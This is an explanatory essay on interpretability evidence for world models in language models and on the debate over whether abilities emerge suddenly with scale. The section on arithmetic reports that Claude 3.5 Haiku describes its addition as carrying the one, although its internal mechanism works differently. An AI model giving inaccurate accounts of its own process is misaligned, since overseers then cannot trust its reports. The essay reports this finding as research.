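It is a fallacy to infer that a network is only a text predictor because it was trained to predict text, but the conclusion might still be true. Similarly, being made of simple parts striking metal doesn't prove that a musical box can't improvise, but it can't. Scott Alexander argues that critics confuse the process that built a network with what the network does. His argument removes a reason for denying that models think, but it isn't evidence that they do. Test scores alone aren't enough evidence either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would converse well just by looking up replies. No real computer could hold such a table, but models could combine smaller tables with shortcuts, so Millière and Buckner ask for evidence about the processing itself.

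### Reading a network and changing it

When a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict some fact from those numbers. For example, to test whether a model keeps track of who holds the keys in a story, researchers could record its activations on thousands of stories, train a probe on the activations from most of the stories, and test it on the rest.

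A successful probe shows that the information is in the network's activations, but the network may not be using it. A powerful probe can also work out the answer itself from other information in the activations. Researchers guard against this by using very simple probes and by running the same probe on a network with random weights, where success would show that the probe was computing the answer itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information in networks, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

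In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. Suppose they change the activations that seem to represent "Anna has the keys" so that they represent "Ben has the keys". If the model then writes that Ben unlocks the door, it was using those activations. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides because it tests cause and effect. However, a clumsy change can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, and showing that a network uses one piece of information doesn't explain the rest of its calculation.

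### A board that nobody supplied

Othello is a game on an 8-by-8 board in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves such as "C4, C3, D3" from 20 million randomly generated games. There were 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. They didn't give the network the rules or tell it that a board existed, and they trained it only to predict the next move, not to win.

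The trained network, Othello-GPT, chose illegal moves about 0.01% of the time. To test for memorisation, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the network without the games that began with it, about a quarter of all games. This copy chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time when tested on the excluded games.

The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% when the team probed a network with random weights. But these probes were small networks themselves. Simpler probes, which could only take a weighted sum of the activations, did little better on the trained network than on the random one.

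The interventions were more convincing. The researchers changed the activations until the probe read one disc as having the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions differed from the legal moves by 2.68 moves on average before the change and 0.12 after it. For positions that can't arise in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised what follows those positions.

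*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the simple probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. Simple probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" were right about 99% of the time, and the researchers could switch a disc's recorded owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations.

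In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The features were highly similar across models, so the representation of the board isn't peculiar to one network.

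Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained on next-token prediction can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are few and exact and there were millions of legal games to train on. Text about the real world contains mistakes, gaps and lies, and there is no list of the world's rules to check a probe against.

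### Rhymes and sums

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a large model's activations hard to read. Researchers therefore train a second network to break these activations down into millions of "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of rabbits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used this method to trace which features influenced which others in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

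In one test the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" and didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, this kind of intervention changed the ending as intended about 70% of the time.

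This is planning in a modest sense, because the model picks the last word of a line early and chooses the words before it to fit. Such planning is compatible with training on one token at a time, because the middle words of a line in a poem depend on how the poet plans to end it, and a model that guesses the last word early can predict them better. But Claude 3.5 Haiku has also had post-training, so the experiment can't show that prediction alone produced the planning.

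The team also asked for 36 + 59. The model used separate pathways for the rough size of the total and its last digit, rather than the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. One pathway estimated that the total was around 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate is 95. The features for "6 plus 9" were also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where they helped predict the year of publication.

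When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. People explain sums that way in the training text, and the model learned to give this explanation separately from learning to add. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it uses. The Anthropic team's tools are also limited. The team estimated that they gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

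In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that several open models do arithmetic with a similar patchwork of rules rather than a general algorithm. They located a small set of neurons that mattered for arithmetic, and most of those neurons followed simple rules. Some respond when the answer lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180, and raise the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to a particular final digit. No single neuron identifies the answer, but their combined effects raise the probability of the correct number the most. When the team disabled the neurons for one kind of rule, the models got worse mainly at the problems where that rule applied.

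Such a collection of rules is more general than a store of remembered sums, because a rule about final digits covers every pair of numbers with those endings, but less general than the procedure children learn, which works for numbers of any length. A model that adds this way can be reliable on short numbers and fail on long ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method in some models of the same kind. These models represent each number as a point on a spiral that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100, like a clock with several hands, and combine the positions of two numbers to find the position of their sum. The two accounts may describe the same neurons in different terms, and researchers haven't agreed on which is more basic.

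Othello-GPT may also rely on a collection of separate heuristics. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that many of the network's neurons apply local rules, such as flipping certain discs when a player has just moved to a certain square and a neighbouring square is occupied. A network can therefore represent the board accurately without learning the rules in the compact form a person would write down.

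### Counting towards the edge of the page

Some text, such as old e-mails and computer code, has a line break whenever the next word would run past a fixed width. Predicting the break requires the line width, the number of characters already on the current line, and the length of the next word. A person can see all this at a glance, but a language model receives tokens, which vary in length, and its input doesn't include the number of characters in each.

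Barez and colleagues note that by 2016 researchers had found single neurons tracking line length in an older kind of network. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length. The model keeps a running count of characters since the last line break, but not as an ordinary number.

Two simple ways of storing the count both have problems. Giving each possible value its own feature would use up 100 features on a minor task. The model could instead use one feature that grows steadily with the count, but *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains in a footnote that a network can't set or read a single value finely enough to tell 41 from 42, and can't easily compare it with another such value.

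The model's solution lies between the two. It resembles a long wire bent into a coil, with marks along it for one character, two characters and so on. The activations correspond to a point on the wire, and a seven-letter word moves that point seven marks along. Coiling fits a long wire into a small space while keeping marks that are some distance apart clearly separate. The model's coil works the same way in six dimensions. When the researchers overwrote the count with a value from elsewhere, the model changed its predictions about where the line would end.

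The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a second coil, separate from the one for the current count. Certain parts of the network rotate one coil against the other so that the two line up when the count is slightly smaller than the line width. A good match therefore means that the line is nearly full. Several of these parts are set to slightly different distances, and together they give a fine estimate of the remaining space. The model compares this estimate with the length of the word it expects next. If lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has 53, there is room for 7 more. If the expected word is "elephants", which needs 10 characters with the space before it, the model predicts a line break.

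The team could also disrupt the model's count by inserting the symbols "@@" into ordinary text. These symbols mark the start of a new section in lists of code changes, and they drew the model's attention away from the real line break. The effect resembles an optical illusion that distorts a person's judgement of length.

Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, yet the model's method has little to do with how often one word follows another. This case supports a narrower conclusion than the rhymes or the Othello board, because line width is a property of text, and a sceptic can correctly say that the network is still only modelling text. But modelling text here includes measuring, comparing and subtracting, so the fact that a model only models text is not a reason to expect little from it.

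### Good directions from a bad map

Evidence on the other side comes from tests of whether a model's knowledge is consistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. By the usual standards, the trained networks seemed to have learned the map. Practically every turn they proposed was possible on the real streets, and a probe could recover the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

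The team then tested whether the networks recognized an intersection as the same place regardless of the route taken to it. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, any continuation possible after one is also possible after the other. A network trained on shortest routes passed this test in only about one case in ten. When the researchers reconstructed the city from the network's directions, the map had hundreds of streets that don't exist, some with impossible angles and some that passed over other streets.

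The flaws mattered once journeys differed from those in the training data. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as a closed road might force a driver to do. A driver with a correct map would find another way, but when each step had a 1% chance of such a change, the network's share of successful journeys fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

Networks trained on random walks handled detours much better than those trained on shortest routes, although they still failed the consistency test about half the time. Shortest routes seldom show how to recover from a wrong turn, so a network trained on them can reach a very low loss without learning to do so. Both kinds of network had the same training objective, so the training text must explain part of the difference. The same study found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on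 random games represented the rules far more coherently than one trained on expert games.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' paths has learned the law of gravity. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it came to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's forces were wrong, and the best-fitting formula the team found for them was convoluted, unlike Newton's law, and different for each sample of solar systems.

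This is less surprising given that Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in 1609, almost eighty years before Newton published the law of gravitation. Anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict where it will go, and the network could likewise do its task of predicting positions without representing forces. Its failure after brief further training shows that it didn't use the masses and distances in a related task, as a physicist would, but they may still have been represented in its activations.

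The 2025 study also helps explain how Othello-GPT can look so good on one test and worse on another. When the researchers trained Othello networks further on new questions about the board, the networks tended to confuse different positions that allow the same next moves, which their original training had never required them to tell apart. Probes can find the whole board in such a network, but when the network learns a new task, it mostly uses the part that mattered for predicting moves.

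Networks that learn by prediction can acquire structure that nobody built in, and how much they acquire depends on which predictions they had to get right. The sceptics were wrong to rule out world models in general, but good predictions don't show that a network has a coherent one. Most of the clear results on both sides come from small networks in artificial domains. The large models in which researchers found the rhymes and the line counts have trained on far more varied text, where inconsistency leads to prediction errors in more ways. Nobody has explained more than a fraction of what these models do.

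### Mechanism and meaning

None of these experiments shows that a model knows what a word like "coconut" refers to. Bender and Koller anticipated evidence from inside networks and replied that internal representations capture only a weak reflection of meaning, such as which words are similar. Othello-GPT's internal board captures more than that, because its parts correspond to squares and it changes as the game changes. But Othello-GPT was never shown a disc, and its 60 tokens would equally fit any other game with the same pattern of legal moves.

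The Othello result weakens one of Bender and Koller's supporting arguments. They held that the text of computer programs, without inputs or outputs, contains no information on how to run them. Lists of Othello moves also contain no board, yet a network trained on them recovered the board, because the state of the board determines which moves are legal. It is less clear whether program text narrows down how to run it as much, because each Othello move shows a consequence of the rules, while the text of a program may not show what the program would do.

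Bender and Koller define meaning in a way that requires an intention to communicate. Under that definition, the structures found inside a network aren't enough to show that it understands language, because one would also have to show that it has intentions. Philosophers who define meaning by the role a word plays in reasoning can accept much more of the interpretability evidence. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether a network understands language even if they agreed on every activation in it.

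The experiments don't show whether a model is conscious. In the interview, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" means a model has no inner life, and treats this as a plain description. Finding that a model plans a rhyme doesn't refute her, because it doesn't show that the model experiences the planning. Finding strange mechanisms inside a model doesn't confirm her claim either. Alexander points out that cells in the human brain track a person's location with doughnut-shaped patterns of activity, which nobody can feel or report.

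## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or only seem to?

OpenAI built GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and trained each with the same objective on 300 billion tokens. The 6.7-billion-parameter model answered about 1% of three-digit addition problems correctly, the 13-billion model 8% and the 175-billion model 80%, according to figures that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) collect in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. But the average loss on ordinary text fell steadily as the models grew.

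If abilities often appear suddenly, a developer could know a model's objective and predict its loss accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do. But some researchers think the jumps come mostly from how people score the tests. The dispute began in earnest in 2023, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

### Flat, then rising

Wei and colleagues, who popularised the term "emergent abilities", looked for tasks on which models score at the level of random guessing up to some scale and well above it beyond that. The researchers measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would expect the larger models to fail too.

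| Test | Model that first beat guessing | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| A mixed arithmetic test | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
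| MMLU and TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were language models from Google and DeepMind. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, and Word in Context tests whether it can distinguish between different meanings of a word.

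Developers have since trained models far beyond these scales, and smaller models soon matched the old results. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Wei and colleagues had already noted similar cases on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On those tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggested better training text and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how the model is built and trained, and it can fall as methods improve.

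The graphs also include few model sizes. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the Gopher results go from 7.1 to 280 billion. A line between two distant sizes looks steep even if the ability would have grown steadily in between.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from how the tests are scored. An addition test usually gives a point only if every digit is right, so a model that gets four of five digits right scores zero, the same as one that writes nonsense.

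Their argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for some constant c and some negative exponent α:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

With the loss in nats, the probability p of the correct token is exp(−loss). Suppose an answer has L tokens, and getting one wrong makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong. Then

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

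If a model writes a five-digit answer with one token per digit, and each digit has an independent probability p of being correct, the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily as p rises, by half a digit for each increase of 0.1. It goes from 2.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.5 at p = 0.9. Over the same range, the chance that the whole answer is correct rises from 3% to 59%, but most of the increase comes late. It gains less than 5 percentage points as p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and 26 points as p goes from 0.8 to 0.9.

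To see what this would look like across models, suppose the loss per digit halves each time the model gets ten times larger.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance a digit is right | Chance all five are right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
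| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model in the table would almost always score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it could not add at all. Measuring its real success rate of 1 in 3,000 would take thousands of questions.

The formula fits GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition well. It implies that the negative logarithm of accuracy also follows a power law in N. A curve of this form through the two smaller models' scores, 1% and 8%, gives about 79% for the largest model, which actually scored 80%. This is only one check, and it is sensitive to rounding, because if the 1% score were really 0.5% or 1.5%, the result would be 87% or 71%. Still, steady improvement on each digit could have produced these scores.

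Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent, which limits how much their explanation can account for. If a model either can add or can't, it will tend to get all five digits right or most of them wrong. In the extreme case, where all five are always right or wrong together, the chance of a correct answer is p, so requiring the whole answer to be correct adds no steepness.

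Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer can be a single letter. The model gets a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses this as a hidden score that grows gradually with scale and must exceed a pass mark. On one question, a tiny increase in probability can turn a zero into a one. But MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, and if models start passing them at many different sizes, the average will rise gradually. The average rises sharply only if models start passing many questions at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

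### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models grew. The team then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved gradually with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model was right more often than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

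Berti and colleagues are not convinced by the graphs. The graph that shows smooth progress in exact answers has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. On some tasks, the score still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. With only four models, it is hard to tell a steep but smooth rise from a sudden jump.

The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. If models really change abruptly, the change should appear under most reasonable ways of scoring a task. Of the 39 scoring methods that BIG-Bench preferred, at most 5 showed possible jumps. Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of the jumps in it appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. This fits the scoring explanation well, but the strength of the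 evidence depends on how many BIG-Bench results used those two methods.

The number of abilities counted as emergent also depends on how a jump is defined. The team used an "emergence score" that divides the total rise by the typical change between neighbouring sizes, and Berti and colleagues report that the score had to exceed 100 for a case to count as emergent. If four models of increasing size had accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the score would be only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

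Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump. They used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. (Later researchers disputed how to read this result.)

In the third test, the team deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks that nobody had described as having emergent abilities. The average error of networks that compressed and reconstructed small photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters showed the same apparent jump when they scored only for getting several in a row right.

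These experiments show that scoring can turn smooth progress into an apparent jump, but not that it did so in every published case. The team says language models might still have emergent abilities. The team also warns that some 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 families of models give close to 90,000 combinations, and a few would probably look like jumps by chance.

### Is a nearly right answer worth anything?

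Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, which reports on the Stanford team's work, uses the example of 100 plus 278. An answer of 376 seems much better than −9.34, so a test that treats them alike misses that difference. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Jason Wei uses a similar example to support the opposite view. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 plus 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little point in giving it partial credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

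Edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues point out that if the right answer is 9724, a model that writes 2724 is only one edit away, though it is off by 7,000. Conversely, a model that writes 9999 for 10000 is off by only 1 but is five edits away.

Both sides are right about different questions. Partial progress is the better test of whether the network changed abruptly, since a network that gets more digits right has improved even if it never gets a whole sum right. But people who total invoices need correct totals, so for them the useful ability does arrive late and quickly, and the change is no less important because the underlying progress was smooth.

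### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of the scoring argument in 2022. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose accuracy was still at chance. But they could not use the smooth loss to explain the jump in accuracy or predict its location. (Later attempts at prediction are a subject of their own.)

They also rescored three tasks in which the model writes an answer, using every scoring method BIG-Bench provided, including some that give partial credit. All three still showed a sharp rise. One task involved converting words from the phonetic alphabet that dictionaries use. On that task, even the loss changed direction noticeably at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply, and Wei later cited it as a reason not to generalise from a few smooth examples. The exact-match argument also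 did not explain the jumps on multiple-choice tasks.

A falling loss is also an unreliable sign of progress on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a small model has to pick the capital of Australia from Sydney, Canberra, Perth and Melbourne. It may learn that the answer should be an Australian city. This raises the probability of "Canberra" and so lowers the loss, but it also raises the probabilities of the other three, so the model is no better at choosing. In three tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, until at some size the probabilities diverged and accuracy rose.

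### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, asked whether pretraining loss predicts a model's abilities better than model size does. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then gave the models twelve tests, using prompts and no further training.

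Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. A small model trained on a lot of text matched a larger one trained on less. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of exams in Chinese, GSM8K (a set of school-level math word problems), and GSM8K's Chinese translation.

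RACE, one of the eight smooth tests, asks multiple-choice questions about a passage and uses the same kind of scoring as MMLU, so scoring can't be the whole reason MMLU stayed flat. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU's greater difficulty explains the difference, because it requires knowledge from the models' training, while RACE supplies the passage.

They also rescored the two sets of exams with continuous measures. The average probability of the correct option stayed near 25% until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this did not mean the models had learned any answers. If each letter is correct equally often, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just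 by becoming less confident. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge of the answers, and the models did not achieve one before the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results from the 2023 paper. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model scored better than guessing, so the smooth curve did not show smaller models gradually learning the tasks. The estimate depends on their assumption about how the Stanford team adjusted the scores for the number of options.

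This is the strongest evidence against a purely scoring-based explanation, but it is evidence of a late start. Above the threshold there is no measurable ability, and below it the scores climb gradually. A graph of such results has a bend and no cliff. Du and colleagues write the relationship as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is here the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, f is a function that increases as the loss falls, and 0 stands for guessing. Since loss falls predictably with model size when the amount of text is fixed, a threshold in loss produces a threshold in size. It also explains how a smaller model with more text can acquire an ability that a larger, less thoroughly trained model lacks.

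The value 2.2 holds only for this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens. The team tried continuous measures on the two exams but not on the mathematics problems, where the score counts only exact answers. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability when their training data differ, so even the exact value of the objective doesn't always determine what a model can do. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which the training text changed partway through, and two models ended up equally good at predicting text but performed very differently on the tasks.

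### One run can jump while the average climbs

Most of these studies trained one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, and the rest failed almost completely. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew.

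Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability. Another researcher using different random seeds might see two successes and report no jump. The average over many runs would rise smoothly, even though few individual networks would have the ability only partially.

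The two groups stayed separate when the team replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure based on the loss. If the scoring had created the split, they should have merged. The team found something similar in the language model Qwen2.5. Repeating the full training would have cost too much, so they reset parts of the model at random 80 times and trained each copy further on text that was 10% MMLU questions. In the version with half a billion parameters, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others reached 25% or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies ended up around 25% or higher. This result reflects learning the test's format more than knowing law or history, and nobody has trained the largest models often enough to check whether they split this way too.

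Individual skills can also appear abruptly within one training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct next token on single examples, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. It stayed very low for a long time and then shot up, at different points in different runs. Exact-match scoring can't explain these jumps, because the researchers measured the probability directly. The Stanford team's derivation assumes that p improves smoothly, but in these small models it did not. Average loss can still fall smoothly if a model learns thousands of such skills at different times.

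Larger samples of finished models suggest instead that abilities improve gradually. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang examined more than 5,700 entries on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve benchmarks. But these models came from many developers and were trained on different text. If each model family acquires an ability at its own size, pooling the families will blur the jumps, just as averaging over seeds does. In another study in the survey, Gu and colleagues controlled the data by mixing invented biographies into web text. Knowledge of the biographies appeared abruptly as models grew, and the change was as clear in the loss as in the test scores.

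On this evidence, the way models are scored accounts for many of the famous sudden jumps in ability, and probably for much of the jump in GPT-3's addition. But some skills do start late or develop quickly, even with better scoring.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that the shape of a test curve is the wrong way to judge emergence. Physicists can describe water by its pressure and flow without following each molecule, because the molecules' collective behaviour has a structure of its own. In this sense fluid behaviour emerges from molecular behaviour, and it need not appear abruptly to do so.

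An abrupt change can also have a dull explanation. A programmer may write most of a program without getting any useful output, then add the last missing loop and find that everything works. Performance has jumped from nothing to perfect, but nobody would call the result emergent. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network that it has formed a compact representation and uses it to produce the behaviour. They list five signs to look for:

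- adding more components leads to a new internal organisation that has a simpler description;
- the system reorganises rapidly at some critical point;
- the system compresses information and uses the compressed form;
- it develops a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- what it learned on one task helps it with different ones.

They require more evidence for emergence in language models than in water because training adjusts each weight individually, using text full of human knowledge. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence. Complex behaviour is more surprising when it comes from simple, interchangeable molecules than when it comes from a model trained on human writing. The more the text already contains about how to do a task, the weaker the case for calling the ability emergent.

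By this standard, the internal board in Othello-GPT is a better candidate than any jump on MMLU. Krakauer and colleagues accept it only as a possible case, since it may be a collection of separate rules and they see only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Their second doubt seems too cautious, because when researchers changed the recorded board, the predicted moves changed to match. Their standard is useful for deciding what a network has learned, but few researchers have applied it to the abilities in this dispute. Berti and colleagues adopt it in their survey and find that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested.

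### Gradual abilities can still be untrained ones

Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether anyone trained the model for it. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody in the dispute denies that large models can do things small ones can't, including tasks they were not trained for. The Stanford team rescored GPT-3's sums without changing the sums or the model's training objective, so even if GPT-3 learned addition one digit at a time, it still learned it from predicting text.

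Whether a model shows an ability can also depend on the prompt. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Lu and colleagues on four families of models and 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that many separate "emergent abilities" were really one, the ability to pick up a task from examples, known as in-context learning. Later models have done much better, so the result may not apply to them. But even if it did, next-token prediction doesn't explicitly train models to do in-context learning.

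The shape of the curve also can't show whether a model memorised its answers. Krakauer and colleagues find that nobody has conclusively ruled out memorisation for the abilities people call emergent.

Whether abilities appear suddenly matters more for the claim that the objective determines them. If abilities improved smoothly as models grew, that claim would be easier to use, because small models would help researchers predict what larger ones will do. Even then, researchers would have to test the models to make those predictions. Du and colleagues used the same objective throughout training, and nothing in its formula marked a loss of 2.2 as a threshold. They found the threshold by giving the models exams.

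## What decides when a new ability appears, and can it be foreseen?

Du and colleagues found the loss at which exam scores start to rise, but not what changes inside a network at that point. Researchers have identified such changes for only a few simple skills, mostly in small models.

Copying is the best understood of these skills. Suppose an article mentions Wollstonecraft, which a model receives as the tokens "Woll", "stone" and "craft". When "Woll" turns up again a page later, "stone" is a good guess for the next token, even if the name never appeared in the training text.

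### A circuit for repeating

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built around parts called attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and training determines which earlier tokens it draws on. Copying a name takes two heads in different layers. The first head adds to every token a record of the token before it, so "stone" carries a record that it followed "Woll". When "Woll" appears again, the second head finds the token with that record and raises the probability of "stone". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call the second head an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it doesn't depend on which words usually go together.

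Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, since later tokens are easier to predict for a model that uses the earlier text well. Models with more than one layer gained most of their in-context learning ability during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss. When the researchers altered the architecture in ways that changed when the heads could form, the timing of the gain shifted to match. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, and the researchers only hypothesize that induction heads account for most in-context learning there too.

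In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time a network takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. They used a minimal task and a modified transformer, so the exact rule may not hold for real language models.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether attention is what delays a skill. They took small open models whose probability for the right token had just risen sharply, and recorded which earlier tokens each attention head drew on. They then imposed the patterns from 16 of those heads on the last saved copy from before the jump, which recovered most of the improvement even though the rest of the network was unchanged. In an artificial task where they knew which positions mattered, they steered attention towards those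 positions from the start of training. The long plateaus disappeared, and the network learned the task almost at once. For these skills, most of the delay comes from learning which tokens to attend to.

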